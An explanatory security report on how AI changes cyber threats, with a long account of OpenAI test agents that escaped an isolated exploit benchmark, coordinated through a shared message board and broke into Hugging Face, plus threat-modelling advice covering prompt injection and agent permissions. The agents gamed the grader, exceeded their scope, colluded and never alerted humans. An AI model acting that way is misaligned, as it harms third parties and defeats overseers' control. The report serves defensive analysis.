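Researchers can also read criminal forums, which show what attackers are doing without anyone first having to detect an attack. On the forums that Sophos watches, some people share prompts and sell access to models, while others dismiss AI or worry that it will take their work writing malware. A recruiter who used to hire call centre staff for phishing has advertised for an AI prompt engineer. The advertisement suggests that using AI well still takes some expertise, which criminals may prefer to hire.

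This evidence suggests that people with little skill can now carry out basic intrusions they could not have managed before. It is unknown whether they have become a large share of attackers.

### Choice of target

The industries under attack have changed little. Technology companies were the most frequent victims in CrowdStrike's data for the ninth year in a row, and most other industries kept roughly the same rank. The largest increases were 17% for academic institutions and 11% for financial services. CrowdStrike attributes these increases to attackers' interest in money and research data, and neither motive is new.

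These figures are a poor test of the prediction that easier access to expertise will make small and neglected victims worth attacking. A shop with 300 customers and an old website is unlikely to pay for professional threat hunters, so it won't appear in their statistics however often criminals attack it. Counting by industry would also hide a shift from large companies to small ones within the same industry. Insurance claims and police reports would be better evidence because they can include victims who have no security company monitoring them, though such victims would rarely know whether the attacker had used AI.

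The records show criminals changing how they approach people. Sophos cites Mandiant figures that attribute 11% of break-ins to voice phishing, in which the criminal phones the victim, and 6% to email phishing. CrowdStrike saw twice as many intrusions through voice phishing in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months. The fall in phishing requests at Anthropic is consistent with this change. But criminals don't need AI to make a convincing call, so the change could have happened without it.

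Attackers have also started targeting AI systems. CrowdStrike reports that in 2025 attackers placed malicious prompts in AI tools at more than 90 organisations to steal passwords and cryptocurrency. Sophos considers attacks on AI development tools the most immediate risk for any organisation with programmers. The move to AI systems is the clearest change of target in the records. It can be explained without economic theory, because many organisations had no AI tools worth attacking a few years ago.

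## Can an AI system attack an organisation when nobody meant it to?

An AI agent can break into an organisation while doing a task for someone who never asked it to attack anybody. This differs from prompt injection, where an outsider supplies the hostile order, and from attacks in which criminals or states point their agents at chosen victims. Investigators, however, usually try to name whoever ordered an attack, such as a criminal gang or a spying group. Threat models also start from an attacker, because a defender who knows what the attacker wants can guess what they will try.

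The best-documented case is from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face was the first to describe the break-in, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI later published a technical report, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' behaviour in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

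### An exam with impossible questions

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which it must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability.

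Many of the tasks were impossible because the flaw couldn't be used to get the flag. ExploitGym estimates that this unintended problem affects 30% to 40% of the target programs. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model in its own tests.

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Some agents with impossible tasks looked for another way to pass and found they could leave each other messages in a software service they shared. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved.

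Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without using the flaw. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym didn't check how they had obtained each flag, so submitting the flags would have been enough to pass. But the agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym, and they assumed in their written reasoning that an automated grader would check. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to deceive the grader they expected, and that work led to the attack on Hugging Face.

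### What they reached

After getting out of the test environment and onto the internet, the agents looked for material related to the test and inferred that Hugging Face might have some. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and used these, along with flaws in the company's own systems, to get further in.

On 11 July the agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's systems. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. By OpenAI's count, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They also altered a private repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's products. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to Hugging Face, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets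 that seemed to be linked to ExploitGym or a similar test. The agents copied some private data into public datasets, where a stranger could have found it.

About 700 agents took part in the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been using the message board for at least four hours beforehand. Nearly all the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Early on 12 July many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and METR couldn't establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day, and nobody knows how much further they would have gone.

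### What METR concluded about their aim

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, and less to steal answers. It read the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned getting information about the grader or access to it, and 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. The grader was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records were for about 30%. OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on stolen solutions, but the two accounts differ less than they seem to, since most agents mentioned both. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test.

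METR's evidence shows that the agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task, which contradicts an early report by Fortune (2026) that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". One agent wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and continued. Some agents also raised ethical objections, but these rarely changed what they did. One agent refused to take part. Another kept using stolen credentials but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered this social engineering. Agents considered whether to alert a human in only three to six of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, and none did so.

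These findings have limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. They had far too much text to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, do most of the analysis. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they had no time to check carefully how it had classified motives. The numbers of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the percentages for each motive.

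### Why motive and deterrence don't help

A security team normally asks who would want to attack the organisation and what they would gain. Hugging Face couldn't have foreseen this attack that way. The agents demanded no ransom and had nobody to sell the data to. They targeted Hugging Face because it might have held something useful for an exam, and they were wrong about how that exam worked. Another company could become a target because it has a file, a password or a spare computer that would help with somebody else's task. Carlini and colleagues' formula for the value of an attack doesn't apply either, since OpenAI was paying for the computing and nobody stood to profit.

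Deterrence works on people who have something to lose. A criminal may fear prison, but an agent can't be arrested, and even the prospect of failing its task didn't reliably restrain these agents. Several deliberately risked or gave up their own chance of passing so that other agents could learn about the grader. A developer who fears a lawsuit may take more care in advance, but can't call off an attack it hasn't noticed.

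Victims have to defend against the same techniques whether or not anyone intended the attack. Elastic, which sells security software, calls the route through Hugging Face "familiar". Hostile data got code running on one machine, and the intruder then collected credentials and moved on to other machines. Elastic says its detection rules already look for this behaviour. It has an interest in saying so, but Hugging Face did detect the break-in itself, with a system that uses a language model to sort through security alerts. The intrusion had spread through its network over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day.

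To investigate, Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the material contained real attack commands. It instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. It advises other organisations to have such a model ready before they need one.

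An intruder with no criminal purpose may be less likely to sell what it takes, but the victim can't know the intruder's purpose at the time. Hugging Face had to replace the stolen credentials, rebuild the affected machines and call in the authorities, as it would have done after a criminal attack.

### How victims find out

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted the company, but only as a customer, to ask whether its data was affected. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to suspicious activity in its own research systems. A day later its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials. The two companies then realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI's warning came nine days after the agents first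 ran commands at Hugging Face.

OpenAI could have intervened earlier and might have prevented the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several signs or failed to act on them. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to agents probing the research network, but the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the shared service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

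The table lists incidents from OpenAI's and METR's reports and, for September, from a complaint that California filed in court.

| Date in 2026 | Outside party | What OpenAI's agents did | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 and 26 May | Hugging Face and several of its users | Used exposed access tokens, in one case to look for a missing file | OpenAI saw some unauthorised internet access around 26 May |
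| 9–13 July | A customer of Modal, a cloud company | Used the customer's system as a base for the attack | Hugging Face contacted Modal on 13 July |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Broke in to learn about the test | Hugging Face, without help; OpenAI told it on 20 July |
| 20 September | An outside chatbot | Allegedly left a training environment and contacted it | OpenAI, within minutes, but the run continued for two hours |

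Other developers have had similar problems. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has disclosed cases in which agents escaped test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. At present, a victim that doesn't detect the break-in itself depends on the developer to notice and disclose it.

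### Who is responsible?

Several parties made the attack easier. Hugging Face's systems had flaws, and some of its users had exposed their credentials. Modal's technology chief, quoted by Willison (2026), said a customer had left a system open so that anyone on the internet could run code on it. But OpenAI built the agents, reduced their safeguards and ran the test. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Intent may matter in a criminal case, but a company can also be liable for carelessness.

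California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. The claims concern how OpenAI secured and monitored its tests and what it told the public about safety, so they don't depend on anyone having ordered an attack. Bonta calls the break-in "the predictable result" of a culture that puts growth before safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified.

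The complaint says that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of these incidents public. It mentions Australian government websites, the Wikimedia Foundation and RubyGems, a collection of software packages. IBTimes UK points out that the figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks, and that no court has tested the allegations.

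California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $400,000, though the court could count violations differently. The state's other demands could cost OpenAI much more. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

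### Misconfiguration or a new kind of threat?

The incident could be an ordinary failure to contain a powerful tool. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks, huge computing budgets and a shared service, with few of the safeguards that its customers' agents have. OpenAI's report describes this as an "outlier scenario". In later experiments, OpenAI found that its normal product settings could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems in the test. If poor containment and impossible tasks fully explain the incident, better isolation and solvable test questions should solve most of the problem.

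But the same report describes similar behaviour in work that had nothing to do with hacking. In May, an agent was filling in a spreadsheet that referred to files it couldn't reach, and it tried to break through the restrictions to get them. Another had to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice website. The site didn't allow this, so the agent took administrator control of its computer and changed the time. Training rewarded the second agent for completing the task, which makes such behaviour more likely in future. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one training run for the model that led the attack.

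Poor containment explains how the agents got so far, but the May cases suggest that they tried because training had taught them to keep looking for a way round any obstacle. The same persistence makes agents useful. This is a good reason to treat unintended attacks as a separate threat, since a company could fix one test environment and see the same behaviour in another. The alleged September escape came after OpenAI had strengthened its security.

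The size of the threat outside AI companies is much less clear. Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from training and testing, often with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction is a preliminary result from its own experiments. Even if it holds, some attempts would still occur when customers run millions of agents. A break-in by a customer's agent, working on an ordinary task with its safeguards on, would be much stronger evidence that other organisations should expect break-ins too.

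## What should an organisation add to its list of threats?

An AI agent that breaks into a company while doing a task for someone else exploits the same weaknesses a criminal would, so an organisation can cover both in one threat model. A conventional threat model lists assets, attackers, entry points and the consequences of a successful attack. AI adds entries to all four lists and makes some existing threats more likely.

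A hypothetical firm of 300 people sells spare parts for commercial kitchens. Its customer-support agent reads customers' emails, looks up orders, sends replies and issues refunds of up to $200. Its 20 programmers use a coding assistant that can run commands and install packages on their computers. About 60 dealers place orders through a web portal that a contractor wrote in 2013. Few people outside the firm have heard of the portal, and no employee understands its code.

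### Assets, attackers, entry points and consequences

Before the firm used AI, its list of assets would have included customer records, money, source code and the ability to take orders. The firm now also has API keys for a model provider, an agent with permission to pay refunds, and help articles that the agent relies on. Someone who changed one of those articles could make the agent give customers a fraudster's phone number.

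An asset can be worth much more to an attacker than to its owner. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues give the example of a patent that cost its owner $1 million but is worth far more to a competitor that already has production lines and customers. The firm could replace its portal with a spreadsheet, but an attacker might want to launch other attacks from the server or steal the dealers' passwords, which some dealers will have used elsewhere.

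The old list of attackers included ransomware gangs, fraudsters who email thousands of companies, and dishonest employees. It left out people who lacked the skill to break into the portal and skilled people who lacked the time. Both groups now belong on the list because AI agents can supply the skill and the time. Other organisations' agents belong on it too, since they may try to obtain a file or a password for reasons nobody at the firm could guess.

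The entry points change most. Because any outside text can mislead an AI system, the firm has to trace where text comes from, as well as which computers can connect to each other. The support agent reads customers' emails and the order database, which includes delivery notes typed into the portal. Anyone with a dealer's login can therefore put text in front of the agent without emailing it. For the coding assistant, the entry points include package descriptions, comments in other people's code and shared settings files.

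The consequences of an attack now include a huge AI bill and an agent that pays refunds or makes false promises in the firm's name. The firm also has less time to prevent an attack. If it installs updates once a month, a fix released on a random day waits about 15 days on average, and the firm installs only about one fix in 15 within two days. Attackers often need no more than two days once somebody publishes a demonstration of the flaw.

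### The firm's threats in order

The table ranks the firm's main threats by how likely each is in the next year and how much harm it would do. The ratings are judgements, because nobody has reliable attack rates for firms like this one.

| Rank now | Rank before AI | Threat | Likelihood | Harm | Reason for the current rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | An intruder uses a stolen staff password to copy or lock files | High | High | Still a main way in, and agents can do the later stages within hours |
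| 2 | 3 | An attacker uses a known flaw in common software before the firm installs the fix | High | High | Attackers often start within days, and the firm updates monthly |
| 3 | 2 | A fraudster poses as a director or supplier and asks for a payment | High | Medium | Tailored emails and cloned voices are cheap, but payment limits restrict each loss |
| 4 | 6 | An attacker breaks in through the dealer portal | Medium | High | Agents can study obscure sites for a few dollars, and the portal connects to the order database |
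| 5 | 5 | A poisoned package, add-on or fake AI tool runs on an employee's computer | Medium | High | It has happened repeatedly, but many malicious versions last only hours |
| 6 | – | A thief uses the firm's AI keys | Medium | Medium | Criminals resell such keys, and the bill can pass $100,000 in a day |
| 7 | – | A hostile message takes over the support agent | Low | High | Confirmed thefts are rare, but the agent can read every order and email anyone |
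| 8 | 4 | A dishonest employee steals data | Low | Medium | Little has changed, and other threats have overtaken it |

The portal rises most in the ranking because its obscurity was its main protection. Its rank also depends on its connection to the order database. If the firm moved the portal to a separate server and transferred orders by hand, a break-in would do much less harm and the threat would fall to near the bottom. The support agent would belong in the top three if it could pay suppliers. The firm should review the ranking once a year and whenever it gives an AI system a new tool.

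The fifth threat extends beyond the programmers. Sophos describes criminals who use advertisements and manipulated search results to deliver malware to people looking for AI tools. Any of the other 280 employees might install such a tool without telling anyone.

The table leaves out stolen weights, model extraction and poisoned training data, because the firm has no model of its own and its provider has to deal with these threats. If the firm fine-tuned a model on its customer records, it would have to add all three.

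### What the main guides help to decide

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes two lists that a firm can use to check for threats it has missed. OWASP (2026) released the latest edition of its list for language model applications in August. SC Media lists its ten risks in this order: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply-chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in retrieval indexes, and improper output handling. Excessive agency means a model has more tools, permissions or freedom than its job needs. Unbounded consumption is uncontrolled use that runs up costs, interrupts a service or lets someone copy a model.

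For this edition, OWASP compared practitioners' opinions with thousands of real incidents. Prompt injection ranked first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it wouldn't have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP says few clear cases reach public databases because companies work hard to prevent injection. That may be right, but the counts would also be low if criminals preferred easier methods, or if victims couldn't tell how their data had leaked.

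Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, quoted by OWASP, says that opinion and incidents agree most clearly on excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third. Zenity sells protection for agents, but the finding fits the invented firm, whose support agent can email anyone. Misinformation is also among the most common problems in the incident data, and the firm's table has no entry for it. The support agent could make up a refund policy without any attacker involved. That is likely but usually cheap to put right, so it would go near the bottom of the table. OWASP's list covers only applications that contain a language model, which leaves a large gap. The firm's portal doesn't contain one, so the list would not help the firm find its fourth-ranked threat.

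OWASP's separate list for agents helps a firm decide how much an agent should do alone. According to FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, its entries include hijacked goals, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, and exploitation of people's trust in an agent. Aikido, a security company, describes the list's principle of "least agency" as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, limited tasks. The firm still has to decide which tasks qualify, for example whether an agent should issue a $200 refund on its own.

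ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, is more useful for deciding what to test. In September 2025 MITRE began labelling each technique "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized". A feasible technique has worked in research, while a realized one has appeared in a real attack, so a firm with little time can start with the realized techniques. But one real attack is enough to earn that label, so it doesn't show how common a technique is. MITRE (2026) also mapped attacks on the OpenClaw assistant to ATLAS to find techniques that attackers rely on and where a single control might stop several attacks.

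Cunningham and Dotter describe work on ready-made tests, starting with prompt injection against a company's chatbot. Their project also expanded ATLAS's coverage of agents, which makes older comparisons misleading. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) gave ATLAS a "No" for systems with several agents or tools, but they wrote before the 2026 additions. They gave Cisco's own framework a "Yes" in all seven of their categories.

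CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* points out that ATLAS describes what attackers do, not which controls to buy. It lists mitigations, but an organisation has to work out for itself which are worth the money. The organisation also needs ATT&CK for ordinary intrusions, including those that AI agents run. MITRE only began to cover agent-run intrusions properly in October 2026.

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework lists results that an organisation should achieve, such as knowing which systems it owns, but doesn't prescribe how to achieve them. The profile covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and thwarting attacks that use AI, so it applies to both the support agent and the portal. It can help managers decide who is responsible for each,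 but it doesn't rank threats. In mid-November 2026 the profile, which NIST now calls the *Cyber SI Profile*, was still a preliminary draft and NIST was reviewing comments, so a company would be unwise to write the draft's wording into a contract.

National cyber agencies give the most direct advice on agent permissions and patching. The British advice to assume that some injections will succeed helps a firm decide what an agent may do. CISA's three-day deadline for the most dangerous flaws gives the firm a target for patching, though it doesn't bind private firms. The deadline can't help with the portal, because no software maker will ever issue a fix for it.

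A firm of 300 people can't work through every guide. It could check its list against OWASP's two lists, use CISA's deadline for common software, and leave the NIST profile until it is final. A free crosswalk in OWASP's *Resources Library* maps 51 weaknesses from four lists to controls, which avoids some duplicated work.

### Controls, and the evidence for them

**Fast patching** is strongly supported as a defence against the second threat. A working fix removes the flaw whether the attacker is a person or an agent, and attackers in the records moved within days of disclosure. This evidence is about attackers' speed, though, and doesn't come from an experiment comparing firms that patch quickly with those that don't. Patching also can't stop an attack that begins before a fix exists.

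The portal needs a different defence. The firm could pay for a review of the code, which AI has made cheaper, but it would then have to repair whatever the review found. Putting the portal behind a separate, well-maintained login system would be quicker. The 60 dealers could still use it, and a stranger's agent would have much less to study. Closing the portal would be safer still.

**Limits on an agent's permissions** are well supported by tests and simple logic, but less so by real use. In tests of CaMeL, restricting what agents could do with untrusted text stopped nearly all the attacks. The firm can start with a simpler design that lets the support agent see only the orders of the customer it is answering, and reply only to the address on the order. Someone sending a hostile email could then obtain little except their own records.

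Ordinary software has to enforce those limits. Rescorla notes that many models respond differently when given the same input twice, so a model that ignores a hostile email in a test may obey it later. OWASP has taken over an Agent Control Standard for enforcing rules while an agent runs, but has not published results showing how many attacks the standard prevents.

The limit on each refund doesn't cap the total loss. An attacker who found a message that tricked the agent into issuing a refund could use it 500 times and collect $100,000 in refunds of $200 each. A daily limit of $2,000 on total refunds, after which the agent stops and calls a person, would reduce the loss far more than a lower limit on each refund.

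The evidence for **human approval** is mixed. Approval can stop a harmful action only if the approver sees what the action is. In July 2026, researchers deceived a browser agent whose approval request mentioned only a click. An employee who approves a hundred harmless refunds a day will probably stop reading the requests. Approval works better for rare actions where a mistake would be expensive, such as changing a supplier's bank details, provided the clerk calls the supplier on a known number to confirm the change. Even for these actions, the evidence comes from individual cases of fraud.

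**Checks on components** have moderately good evidence behind them, mostly from hindsight. The malicious versions of Nx and the altered Claude Code extension were each available for less than half a day, so a rule against installing anything less than three days old would have kept out both. The rule works because other people install new versions immediately and discover the problem, so it would be less effective if everyone adopted it.

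Waiting three days also conflicts with patching within three days. The firm can make waiting the normal rule and let one named person waive it for an urgent security fix after confirming the fix on the maker's own website. Scanning components helps too, but a scanner is itself a component that attackers can compromise, and TeamPCP reached LiteLLM through one.

**Caps on AI spending** have the clearest benefit, though a narrow one. If a firm normally spends $200 a day, a hard limit of $1,000 stops a thief with its API keys from running up more than $1,000 in charges a day. An alert without a limit may be too slow, because thieves can send thousands of requests a minute.

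A usage cap doesn't prevent data theft, and an attacker could use up the allowance to shut down customer support. The firm therefore needs separate limits for the support agent and the coding assistant, with a small quota for each customer. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP recommends such quotas.

**Deception** has the weakest evidence, at least as a way of wasting an attacker's effort. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues express an attacker's expected gain as:

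U = pqV − C

V is what the target is worth to the attacker, p is the chance of reaching it, and q, between 0 and 1, reflects how genuine and useful the attacker expects the result to be. C is the cost of the attack. The attacker has a reason to continue as long as U is above zero. Decoys can raise C or reduce p and q.

Suppose access to the portal is worth $2,000 to a criminal and q is 1. With the 8% success rate and $4 cost per site from the campaign against online shops, the expected gain is $156. Even if decoys raised the cost to $40, the expected gain would still be $120. To make the attack unprofitable at the original cost, decoys would have to reduce the chance of success to below 0.2%.

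Cantelli-Forti and colleagues did not measure the cost to attackers. They also found that some models printed their own reasoning while imitating a server, which would show an attacker that the server was a decoy.

The evidence is stronger for using decoys as alarms. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a fake password, so any attempt to use one suggests an intruder. Amazon's decoys exposed a campaign that had been stealing AI keys for weeks. The firm could put a fake key on the portal's server and another in its source code. This would cost almost nothing, but it would only help if someone responded to the alerts, including at weekends.

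### Do AI threats distract from passwords and patches?

A sceptical manager could object that most losses still come from stolen passwords and unpatched software, so a long list of AI threats will misdirect money. Much of the evidence supports this. Google found that attackers who use agents still get in by the same methods as before, prompt injection accounts for very few of the incidents OWASP counts, and the firm's top three threats all predate its AI tools.

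But the biggest threat isn't always the best one to spend more money on. For deception systems, Cantelli-Forti and colleagues require the defence to cost less than the loss it prevents, and the same rule works for any control. The figures below are invented. A login key is a small device that works only with the genuine website, so a fake login page can't capture anything useful from it.

| Measure | Cost in the first year | Yearly chance of the loss | Size of the loss | Expected saving |
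|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login keys for all staff | $40,000 | Falls from 10% to 4% | $1 million | $60,000 |
| A scanner for hostile prompts | $40,000 | Falls from 2% to 1% | $500,000 | $5,000 |
| Narrower permissions for the support agent | $2,000 | Falls from 2% to 0.5% | $500,000 | $7,500 |

On these figures, the manager is right about the scanner, which costs eight times what it saves. The login keys are worth buying and save the most. But narrowing the agent's permissions saves more per dollar than either, even though the threat it addresses is only seventh on the list. Several AI controls are similarly cheap because they only involve changing a setting.

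Loss statistics can also hide AI's role in an attack. The malware in Nx used coding assistants to look for secrets on programmers' computers. If a criminal later used one of those secrets to break into a company, an investigator might record the case as a stolen credential. Stolen passwords could then account for most losses even if more of those passwords were leaking through AI tools. Past losses are also a poor guide to the risks of newly installed systems.

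The objection is much stronger against buying special products for threats that have rarely caused losses than against re-examining old software. The portal is the kind of neglected system the sceptical manager wants to fix, and the firm had put it last on its list because no attacker seemed likely to bother with it.
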